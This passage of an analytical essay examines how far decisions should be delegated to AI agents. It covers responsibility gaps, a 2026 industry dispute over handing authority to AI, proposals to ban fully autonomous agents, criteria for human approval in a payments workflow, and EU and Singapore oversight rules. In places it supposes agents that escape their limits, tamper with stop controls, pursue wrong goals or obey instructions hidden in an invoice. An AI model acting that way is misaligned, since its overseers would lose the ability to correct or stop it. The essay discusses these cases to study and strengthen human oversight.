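Better evidence about an AI's aims also weakens the case against a permanent handover. With these figures, a permanent handover breaks even when the chance of a wrong aim is one in six, and below that it saves lives on average. But the harm an ambulance system can do is limited. If AI governed a country, the harm from a wrong aim (w) could be so large that no feasible test would make its probability (q) small enough to justify a permanent handover.

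### Someone to answer for the decision

Some philosophers object to a handover even if the system has the right aims. Andreas Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that people ordinarily answer for a machine only if they can control it and roughly foresee what it will do. A machine that keeps learning in use may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could foresee. Blaming them would be unfair, and there is nobody else to blame. Matthias concluded that society has to either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility do not cover.

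Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to weapons. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. Blaming its programmers could be unfair because they may have warned the army that they could not predict its choices, and blaming the commanding officer could be unfair because the officer did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using these weapons is unethical because a just war requires somebody who can fairly take responsibility for such deaths.

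Sparrow's argument depends on the special rules of war, in which soldiers kill on purpose, so only a weaker form of it applies to an ambulance service. A family whose father died waiting for an ambulance may care about more than outcomes. They may want fewer such deaths, and also want someone who has to explain his death and could lose a job over it.

Adding a person to the process does not necessarily meet this demand. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) described how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a human operator who had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but here the operator takes the blame and the technology is protected. In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, whose job was to monitor the car,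 and found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver had been looking away from the road and deserved some blame, but automation complacency made such a lapse likely, and Uber's safety plan relied on the driver paying attention.

An overseer without real control also fails Matthias's test for responsibility. A clerk who approves 500 payments a day can't foresee what the agent will do and has too little time to control it. The official who adopts the system, sets its limits and can withdraw it is more responsible for what it does. Responsibility is therefore a better argument for giving that official real authority than for putting a person in every decision.

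This solution leaves part of the gap open. The official can explain why the service adopted the system and how it has performed, but perhaps not why no ambulance came on one particular night. Legally requiring the service to always pay compensation would help the family financially but wouldn't give them an explanation. How much the missing explanation matters depends on how many lives the system saves. It would be hard to defend keeping a much deadlier service just because its staff can explain each death.

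### A claim to decide, even badly

People may also have a right to make some decisions even if an AI would make them better. A competent adult may refuse an operation that every surgeon recommends. Few citizens would accept rule by a neighbouring country just because its civil servants make fewer mistakes. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei makes a similar comparison with autocracy. Amodei argues that speed would not justify giving up self-determination, even if a central authority could decide more efficiently. Teslo objects that it is hard to see where most of humanity would consent to an AI directing its future.

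Evidence about performance cannot answer this objection, because the objection is that outcomes are not what matters most. But people have a stronger right to decide about their own affairs than about risks to others. A patient who refuses surgery bears the consequences, while a bad driver may kill somebody else. Self-determination is therefore a weak reason to keep human drivers, but a much stronger one to keep elected governments.

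A defender of handover might reply that a nation could vote to let AI govern it, and that preventing this would violate self-determination. The journalist Garrison Lovely argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) that a legitimate process would start with whether to build such AI at all. Lovely predicts that the public would refuse, though no such vote has been held. A stronger objection is that even a real majority can consent only for itself. Unless the decision were revocable, voters 30 years later would live under a government they had no part in choosing.

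In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that someone with a kind master is not free, even if they may do as they please every day, because the master could stop them at any time. By the same reasoning, even if a benevolent AI let people run their own lives, they would govern themselves only if they could overrule it.

### The dispute of November 2026

In autumn 2026 AI companies quarrelled publicly over these questions. On 22 October Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI, gave a lecture at Harvard. He criticised the industry's assumption that AI will take increasing control of companies and governments, which he calls the "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people share this view because they think the outcome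 is inevitable, not because they think it is good. "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy," he added. On 18 November OpenAI published Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay adapted from the lecture, with a note that the views were his own.

Ball argued that believers in the consensus had overestimated how quickly AI would displace people. If someone had described today's systems to them five or ten years ago, he said, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is evidence only about the speed of displacement, which could still eventually be complete. Ball acknowledged that he might be wrong, and said that many basic tenets of liberalism might have to be abandoned if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors. People would then step back even if nobody had persuaded them to, because companies that kept people in charge would lose their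 customers.

On 25 November Mills reported that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, so the report is weak evidence of how widespread the view is. Mills also cited earlier remarks by Amodei, who said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" in a February interview that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in humans. But Mills noted that Amodei expects "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if humans decide worse. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control, and that the company trains Claude not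 to undermine human oversight.

Executives at rival companies had been speaking against a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Castro reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a *New York Times* conference that month.

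Amodei replied the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will to AI, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He also said that Axios had blurred the difference between letting AI govern and letting it complete a task. He opposes letting AI govern but has a more mixed view of letting it complete a task, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. For driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish, he thinks more autonomy is clearly desirable in many cases and will save many lives. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not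 want to ‘surrender human free will’*.

The reply did not settle what Amodei believes. Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his previous remarks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended him in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), finding the reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements and calling the Axios framing uncharitable. Williams disagrees in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), considering support for a handover a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and saying that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit.

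Amodei, Altman and Wang publicly give the same answer about who should govern. But all three help run companies that compete to automate more work, and Anthropic had first sold shares to the public only a week before the exchange. Their statements are therefore a poor guide to what each company would do if human control became expensive. It is still disputed whether a company can automate task after task without also handing government over to AI.

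### When delegated tasks add up to governing

Amodei's distinction is clear for a single task, since a self-driving car doesn't decide where the roads go. It is less clear when AI takes over many tasks. A city council could bring in AI systems one at a time to dispatch ambulances, select tax returns for audit, assess benefit claims, set water charges and forecast revenue, each outperforming the officials it replaces. Ten years later, the council would be voting on a budget built on one system's forecasts and judging that budget by figures from the others. AI systems would be making most of the decisions about who gets money, help or an inspection, even though the councillors never voted to let AI govern the city.

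The council still governs in an important sense if it can change the systems' objectives and take the tasks back. But it might be able to take back any one task without being able to take back all of them. Suppose that replacing each system requires 40 trained officials and the council keeps 50 in reserve. It can replace any one system, but if a faulty forecast has corrupted all five, it needs 200 officials. Autonomy boundaries written task by task would not reveal this problem, so the council would also need a limit on how much it delegates in total.

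Councillors may also lose the ability to tell when they should intervene, even if they keep all their legal powers. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose comments Castro connects to the dispute, fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science.

Amodei's exceptions suggest that he sees part of the problem. He accepts that society may need to slow or stop some automation if it threatens severe job disruption. No single automated job causes mass unemployment, so this exception already depends on the combined effect of many tasks. He makes another exception for AI that helps to build the next generation of AI without adequate human supervision. This is already relevant at Anthropic, where Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the codebase in September, according to The Straits Times.

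The distinction between performing tasks and governing is harder to apply to the economy Amodei described in *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which AI systems would distribute resources to people. An AI system could complete that task from start to finish, but distributing resources is also one of the main things governments do. Amodei presented this economy only as a possibility, and noted that the distribution could derive from human values. Even so, a rule that lets AI perform tasks but forbids it to govern gives no clear answer here.

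Amodei relies on democratic processes to keep AI under control, but these may be too slow. Lovely quotes a February interview in which Amodei suggested that representative governments could have input into Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the model's values. Amodei added that he would not do this today "because the legislative process is so slow". A legislature too slow to help set a system's aims will probably be too slow to correct them. In September Amodei proposed some form of joint oversight by democratically elected governments, which he said would take years, and called for the ability to slow AI development deliberately. Slowing development would help only if governments used the time to build that oversight.

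Mowshowitz agrees that some decisions will pass to AI, and gives his own coding agent as an everyday example. He is more troubled that opponents of a handover have no stable alternative. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes using AI monitoring to keep people in control and to keep well-behaved systems ahead of dangerous ones. Mowshowitz objects that this would require a cap on the rate of AI progress, which Barak does not know how to set. In his view, every plan other than not building superintelligent AI amounts to a handover or something at least as bad. This does not show that a handover would be good, but people who oppose one still need a workable alternative.

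### The case for a ban

Other researchers would prohibit full autonomy in much less powerful systems. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues (2025) sort AI agents into five levels. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses which tools to use and when to continue. At the highest, it writes and runs new code, which the paper describes as acting beyond predefined constraints. Mitchell and colleagues considered how each level affects values such as safety, privacy and trust, and concluded that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. They would therefore permit only agents over which people keep some control.

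Mitchell and colleagues support their case with a false alarm from 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People checked the warning against other systems and found it was wrong. If a machine had been free to retaliate by itself, the error might have started a nuclear war. The example is persuasive for nuclear weapons, where one mistake could be catastrophic and irreversible, but it is much weaker support for a rule about all agents, since most could never do comparable damage.

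The strongest objection is that rising risk does not determine where to draw the line. If every step up in autonomy adds risk, the same reasoning counts against each of the lower levels that Mitchell and colleagues accept. To justify banning only the top level, they need to show that its risks exceed its benefits, or that something different happens there. The definition is also a poor guide to danger. Coding agents write and run new code every day, often in isolated environments where a mistake wastes a few minutes, while the payments agent could send a company's money to a thief without running any code.

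The phrase "beyond predefined constraints" suggests a narrower and more defensible ban, covering only agents that can escape every limit people have set, including the power to stop them. Such agents differ in kind from others because people could not correct their mistakes, which is also the reason for caution about a permanent handover. This narrower ban would allow ordinary coding agents, but it would also allow many dangerous systems, since an agent that stays within its limits can still do great harm if somebody has set those limits badly.

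Either kind of ban would also lead to deaths if a fully autonomous system would have saved lives. Mitchell and colleagues can reply that an agent with some human control may provide most of the same benefits. That is plausible when people have time to act, as in drug design, but less so when a decision must be made within seconds. Human control also requires that people can check the system against other information, not just that they are present. In 1980 people averted disaster because they could check the warning against other sensors. If the faulty computer had been their only source of information, they would have had little reason to doubt it.

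## Choosing in advance which decisions stay with people

A ban on fully autonomous agents would settle only the extreme cases. An organisation would still have to decide whether to involve a person in each thing an ordinary agent can do. Five questions help: how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it, how soon somebody would notice, whether a person would have the time and information to judge the action, and whether somebody has to be accountable for the decision.

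These questions are mostly about the action rather than the agent, so the answers change little when a better model arrives. IMDA also asks organisations to assess the likelihood of an error, which depends on factors such as the complexity of the task and how much outside content the agent reads. A company needs both assessments, but the likelihood of an error can change with every update, so a rule meant to last for years should start from the action.

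### The five criteria

The size of the harm, L in the value formula, depends heavily on what the agent can change. An agent that can only read supplier records might leak them, but it can't redirect a payment. The worst plausible loss matters as well as the average.

If the company can easily undo a mistake, a reviewer can check the action afterwards. But undoing it often depends on people outside the company. IMDA notes that a change is hard to reverse if it triggers an obligation, such as a contract or a sale. The agent can delete an order from the company's records, but by then the supplier may have shipped the goods. Companies can make some actions easier to undo. If new bank details took effect only after five days, and the company immediately notified the supplier at its old address, the supplier could object before any money moved.

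A reversible mistake still does damage until somebody notices it. A simple way to write the loss is

L = s + r·t

Here s is the harm done at once, r is the harm that each further week adds, and t is the number of weeks before someone notices and stops it. A mistaken payment of $2,000 costs $2,000 no matter when the company discovers it. A wrong change to the bank details of a supplier who receives $2,000 a week costs nothing on the first day, but $12,000 if the supplier takes six weeks to complain. Some errors are never discovered. An employer that wrongly rejects a job applicant will probably never find out how well that person would have done the work.

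A reviewer's catch rate depends largely on whether they have the time and information to judge an action. Dayos, the company with the IT agent, scored each type of ticket on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Information matters as much as time. A clerk who sees only the agent's summary of a forged letter is unlikely to spot the forgery, even with an hour to spare. If nobody can judge the action, an approver mainly gives the company someone to blame, and the company would do better to limit the action or find an automated check.

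Accountability can justify involving a person even when the person adds little accuracy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* recommends the lowest level of autonomy for high-stakes expert work, partly because leaving the user out can make it unclear who is responsible. Two of IMDA's cases follow this approach. At Bank of Singapore, agents make no decisions but draft memos on the sources of customers' wealth, which human reviewers approve. X0PA, which sells recruitment software, keeps people in charge of shortlisting and final selection, so rejected applicants who ask why can at least speak to someone who made the decision.

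### Sorting the payments agent's actions

The table applies the criteria to the payments agent's four actions. The answers would differ in a company with different suppliers or stricter bookkeeping.

| | Draft a payment | Pay an invoice | Change bank details | Close a supplier's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | A few minutes of a clerk's time | Usually one invoice | Every payment until someone notices | A missed delivery, perhaps a lost supplier |
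| Can the company undo it? | Yes | Often, if the money went to a real supplier | Rarely, once a thief has moved the money | The account, yes; the lost goodwill, perhaps not |
| When would someone notice? | Before any money moves | At the next monthly reconciliation | When the supplier complains | When the supplier refuses an order |
| Can a person judge it in time? | Yes, but it is seldom worth the trouble | Yes for one, but not for 500 a day | Yes, with a telephone call | Yes, if the buyer knows the supplier |
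| Must someone answer for it? | No | For large sums | Yes | Yes |
| Boundary | Agent acts alone | Agent pays small matching invoices; a clerk approves the rest | An employee telephones the supplier first | The buyer approves |

The criteria agree on drafting payments and changing bank details. Closing an account is easier to misjudge, because one click reverses it in the software but doesn't undo the supplier's reaction. Invoices need to be divided by amount, since larger wrong payments do more harm and the clerk's time is limited.

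### When the criteria conflict

Suppose the agent finds at 3 a.m. that somebody has changed the bank details of 30 suppliers since midnight, and a payment run worth $400,000 starts in five minutes. A person should decide what to do, because the sum is large and the company might never recover it, but everyone who could decide is asleep.

The company can resolve this conflict by setting separate rules for holding and releasing a payment run. Holding the run incurs some late fees but is easy to undo, so the agent can do that alone, while only a person may release the money. IMDA similarly advises denying an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable.

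That default works only if refusing does little harm. If a shipment of vaccines will spoil unless the agent pays an $8,000 customs bill before morning, refusing is irreversible too. A person then has to decide in advance. At Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong whose payroll agent IMDA describes, the human resources director does this before each monthly payroll run by authorising a maximum total transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks anything outside the authorisation. The vaccine importer could similarly authorise payments of up to $10,000 to the customs office's usual account, so that the agent could pay the bill overnight within a limit set by a person.

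### Fixed and conditional boundaries

Most of the boundaries in the table exist because the agent might make a mistake. These should be conditional, because evidence that the agent makes fewer mistakes weakens the reason for them. The company can test whether a boundary should be fixed instead by asking whether it would still want a person involved if the agent had a perfect record.

If the agent were reliable enough, the company almost certainly wouldn't need a person to decide on a $300 invoice. It might still want a person to decide whether to close the account of a supplier of 20 years' standing, because the owner thinks the supplier deserves to hear the decision from someone who made it. The company also requires an employee to telephone the supplier before bank details change. However well the agent reads letters, the call is valuable because it reaches the supplier through a channel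 that a forger doesn't control. But this reason doesn't require an employee to make the call. If an agent could one day do it equally well, the company could keep the call as a fixed requirement and let the choice of caller depend on the agent's performance.

A boundary may be fixed for accountability, or because people value doing the task themselves. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives the example of someone learning a language, who gets no practice if the agent produces the whole translation. A company might likewise have trainee accountants reconcile some accounts by hand, since it will later need people who know how to do it.

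The power to stop an agent has a different justification. In the Singapore Consensus, an international report on AI safety research with a companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) hold that operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent must not be able to tamper with these controls. They name no performance record that would make these controls unnecessary. This is sensible, because operators most need to be able to stop an agent when its good record has turned out to be misleading.

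Some boundaries could in principle change with evidence but are fixed in practice. If we ignore good actions blocked by mistake, a check is worth its cost when the probability of harm is above c/(d·L), where c is the cost of a review, d is the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches and L is the loss from a harmful action. If a review costs $5, the reviewer catches 60 per cent of harmful actions and each one that gets through loses $10 million, the check is worthwhile unless fewer than one action in 1.2 million is harmful. A company that takes such an action 200 times a year would need 6,000 years just to observe 1.2 million of them. It can reasonably treat the boundary as fixed until somebody finds a better kind of evidence or a way to reduce the loss.

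Fixed boundaries cost a company more as agents improve, because it gives up larger savings each year. The company should therefore set few of them and record the reason for each, so that a later manager can tell whether a boundary rests on a principle or on an old worry about a weak model. The law also imposes some boundaries, whether or not the company agrees with the reasons for them.

### Why decide beforehand

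If a company waits to decide about each check until the agent seems ready, no particular moment prompts the decision, because reliability usually improves a little at a time. Suppose a monthly update cuts the payments agent's error rate by a fifth each time. With the figures used earlier, the clerk's check is worth about $53 per payment at the start and about $1 after nine updates, and it loses about 60 cents per payment after ten. The tenth update changes the check's value by less than $2 per payment, so it is unlikely to prompt anyone to review the check.

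Meanwhile the company comes to depend on the agent. Processing invoices is now cheap, so the company takes on more suppliers and moves its clerks to other work. If the volume grows from 500 to 2,000 payments a day, reviewing each one for four minutes would take 133 hours a day, or about 17 full-time clerks. A finance director who then wonders whether the agent has too much freedom also has to consider hiring 17 people, and most of the evidence about the agent will come from its own logs. It would have been much easier to answer that question honestly before the clerks moved to other work.

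Bengio and colleagues cite evidence of this pressure from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report that accompanies the model. According to the card, more autonomy makes casual oversight harder and gives users an incentive to provide less of it.

Deciding early also preserves evidence. The company can measure what share of errors its clerks catch only while they still check payments. If it removes them before measuring this, it will have nothing to compare the agent with when somebody proposes bringing them back.

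The case for deciding in advance is weaker if an outside event, such as the renewal of the agent's contract, will force a decision anyway. Even then, the company will be in a stronger negotiating position if it can still do the work without the agent.

### If nobody can foresee the right threshold

One objection is that a company can't know today what error rate will be low enough in two years, because both the agent and its mistakes will have changed. For instance, a threshold for misread invoices wouldn't cover an agent that obeys instructions a criminal has hidden inside an invoice. A bad threshold may be worse than none. If it is too strict, the company pays for useless reviews, and if it is too lax, managers can remove a valuable check and point out that they followed the rule.

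The best reply is to leave the threshold open but decide now who will set it, what they will measure, when they will do it, and what happens if they don't. Terminal 3's payroll rule already works this way. The company decides in advance who sets the ceiling, when, and how to calculate it, and the amount changes with each month's payroll.

A procedure doesn't entirely solve the problem, because whoever sets the level later may depend on the agent. It helps if they have to choose the level before they see the results. In January, the finance director could announce what record through March would justify a higher payment limit in April. A director under pressure to cut costs could still choose an easy target, so this protects the company better against neglect than against bad faith.

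Another option is to make autonomy depend on a safeguard instead of an error rate. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's cases, sorts its agents into five levels. It is installing software that enforces its policies on agents while they run, before it enables the higher levels. MSD can check whether this software is in place without predicting how reliable future agents will be. But a working safeguard doesn't show that an agent is reliable, so a company that relies on this condition alone is assuming that the software will stop whatever goes wrong.

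### What Singapore's guidance leaves open

The Singapore Consensus and IMDA's framework both advise organisations on where to keep people involved. IMDA staff helped to organise the Consensus, and its companion report cites the framework, so agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent groups of experts would be.

IMDA is more specific about which actions need approval. It lists four triggers:

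- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- limits that users set for themselves, such as approving any purchase above a certain sum

IMDA's January 2026 version had the same four triggers. The May revision added case studies and more detailed advice on keeping approval effective, such as showing the reviewer the risk of an action and requiring a written justification for high-risk decisions.

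The list still leaves the payments company with a difficult choice. IMDA gives payments as an example of an irreversible action that may need approval, but it also describes having a person approve only payments "above a predefined amount". It doesn't suggest an amount, which is reasonable because losing $1,000 is trivial for a bank but serious for a café. In a national framework, IMDA could still ask every organisation to write down its own figure and what would change it. IMDA advises organisations to define checkpoints for human oversight and audit them, but it doesn't ask them to state what record would justify removing a checkpoint.

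The same gap affects IMDA's advice on measuring oversight. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or modify an agent's actions, and warns that a low rate may mean they are approving without looking. But a good agent would also produce a low rate. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect reviewer rejects 0.1 per cent of payments, and so might a careless one who rejects a few at random. An organisation could tell the two apart by inserting known errors and checking how many each reviewer catches.

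The Consensus is clearer about how a boundary should move. Its principle on human oversight lets organisations relax approval requirements if agents prove reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Bengio and colleagues tell developers to use performance data to decide when to do this, and tell companies that deploy agents to match human involvement to the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action. They don't specify how reliable an agent must be, over how many actions, or by which measure.

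Giving developers this role is also questionable. A developer sees results from many customers and may detect rare failures that a single company would miss. But it also profits when customers automate more, and an agent's record on other companies' invoices may not predict how it handles the payments company's. The payments company would be wise to treat the developer's data as a reason to run its own test before deciding whether to drop the check.

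Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that governance lags behind the way organisations grant and adjust autonomy. They also say their controls address agents that malfunction, are compromised, or are misused, but not agents that work exactly as built but effectively pursue the wrong goals. "Earned" autonomy gives little protection against the second kind, as the ambulance example showed.

The practical cases are not much more precise. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company in IMDA's collection, has employees vet messages from outsiders before they reach its public-facing agent. The company expects this check to become unnecessary as the agent grows safer and more reliable, but IMDA's account includes no test for when that has happened. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital public services, came closer to setting conditions for loosening its limits on coding assistants. According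 to *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, a summary of the revision by the law firm Rajah & Tann, GovTech first allowed only its own employees to use the assistants, on low-risk systems and without external tools. It used that phase to build central logging and monitoring and to test its defences against attack. Rajah & Tann list these preparations but no result that would have kept GovTech in the first phase.

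In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) describe four stages, from an agent that only advises to one that works with considerable autonomy inside rules people can audit. They want each move to depend on demonstrated reliability, not "assumptions of readiness". They illustrate this with an agent that answers customers' emails, but they don't report a trial. Like Singapore's government, they set no numerical standard for moving up a stage, so two companies could both follow their advice even if one dropped human approval after 200 error-free payments and the other after 20,000.

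## Boundaries set by law and military policy

A company can decide when to stop having a clerk approve invoices, but the law requires a person for some decisions. In the European Union, the main rule is Article 14 of the AI Act, which applies to "high-risk" systems. The Act classifies most of these by their use. Software that ranks job applicants, rates borrowers or decides who receives welfare benefits is usually high-risk. The payments agent probably isn't, because it pays a company's suppliers and makes no such decisions about individuals.

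### What Article 14 requires

Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee.

Paragraph 3 divides the work between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable the overseer to do. The right-hand column applies each item to a bank that uses AI to score loan applications.

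| Paragraph 4 | What the overseer must be able to do | A loan officer's version |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies | Knows that the system learned from few self-employed borrowers, and notices if it starts rejecting nearly all of them |
| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Remembers that a precise-looking score can be wrong |
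| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Knows whether a score of 620 means a 5 or a 15 per cent chance of default |
| (d) | Decline to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Approves a loan that the system would refuse |
| (e) | Intervene, or halt the system safely with a "stop" button or similar | Suspends scoring and passes the waiting applications to colleagues |

The provider can supply most of (d) and (e) by adding the right controls. The other three are much harder to build into a product because they depend on the loan officer's knowledge and attention. The provider has to enable all five only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article sets no minimum share of mistakes that overseers must catch and no test of whether they catch any. A court could read "effectively" in paragraph 1 as requiring some evidence that overseers find mistakes, but a bank that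 reads only the list could conclude that a manual, a warning and a button are enough.

Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it. Even a separate second check adds little if the same lookalikes fool both people. The EU or a member state may waive the two-person rule by law in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the rule disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to someone losing their liberty.

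The compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains that Article 26(2) separately requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 combines a fixed boundary with a conditional one. Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a provider with a long record of safe use might argue for lighter measures. But paragraph 1 has no exception for systems that perform well, so somebody must still be able to oversee the credit-scoring system even if it makes few mistakes.

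None of this binds anyone yet, because the EU amended the Act to delay the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products.

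### Decisions made solely by machines

An older European rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, put their own case and contest the decision.

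The obvious way around Article 22 is to have an employee click "approve" on each automated decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan because of a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's argument, the applicant could have challenged only the lender, which could not explain the score.

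In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's decisions to deactivate the accounts of drivers the company suspected of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic.

However, if a score is very accurate, conscientious and careless lenders will both follow it nearly every time. Under the SCHUFA test, a lender worried about Article 22 might therefore overrule some correct scores just to look independent, which would harm applicants or the bank without improving oversight. The Dutch approach avoids this problem by focusing on what the reviewers did. For instance, a court could check whether they ever spoke to the driver or saw evidence that the system had not used.

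Britain has since loosened its version of this boundary through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets organisations make more decisions without a person, as long as people can still contest them. The Act keeps a stricter rule for sensitive data such as health records. It treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement".

### Whether overseers can do what the law asks

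These laws assume that a person with the right powers will use them well. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, tested that assumption against existing research. He collected 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents on disputed American tools that score criminal defendants or families reported for child neglect. He sorted them by their central principle. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 called for officials to keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

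Green found little support for any of the three approaches. Restrictions on solely automated decisions miss most controversial cases, because a person already makes the final decision. Human discretion often makes results worse. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges regularly overrode risk scores, often to detain defendants whom the tool had recommended releasing, and they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

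Requiring "meaningful" oversight did not solve the problem either. None of the seven documents defined the word precisely, though they suggested that overseers should be able to disagree with the system, understand it and weigh other information. In the experiments Green cites, explanations sometimes made people trust wrong advice more, and training reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it. This is a problem for Article 14, which depends on overseers understanding a system's output and staying aware of their own bias.

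Green also argues that requiring oversight can do harm by making a bad system look acceptable. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Two officers were disciplined for a failure that the people who bought the system could have predicted. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that can't change any sentence, because it can only improve sentences by changing some of them.

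Green's evidence is limited because he ran no new experiment and most of the research he relies on concerns people who receive a score or prediction, which is a different job from monitoring an agent through a long task. In one counterexample from that research, staff who used the child-neglect tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. It can also be hard to tell whether an override is a mistake, because a judge may have considered something that the tool leaves out. The research supports the claim that people often fail at oversight and that nobody should assume they will succeed, but it doesn't show that they always fail.

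Green would instead require the agency to justify the system before using it. It would first have to show in writing that the algorithm suits the decision at all. If the plan relied on human oversight, the agency would also need evidence that people could provide it. Researchers would test the oversight in a laboratory, first with members of the public because that is quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would provide it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report, as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does for surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring officials' use of the system.

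No policy in Green's survey required such a test before deployment. At the bank, the test would involve giving loan officers applications that included some wrong scores and counting how many of those scores they corrected. Article 14 requires the provider to make such corrections possible, but Green would want evidence that loan officers make them.

A laboratory test can overstate how well reviewers perform, however, because people pay more attention when they know they are being tested. Green's proposal also puts most of the burden of proof on the algorithm. When an algorithm is trustworthy but the decision needs a lot of human discretion, he would leave the decision entirely to people until research shows that the algorithm helps them. But officials working alone make errors too, and his rule doesn't require the same proof from them. If the agency's present decisions are poor, waiting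 for evidence also harms people. It would be fairer to test officials alone, the algorithm alone and the two together on the same cases.

### Human judgment over weapons

In war, a wrong decision can kill people within seconds, but waiting for a person to decide can also be fatal. The US Department of Defense's main rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention, but senior officials must review most of them before development and again before use.

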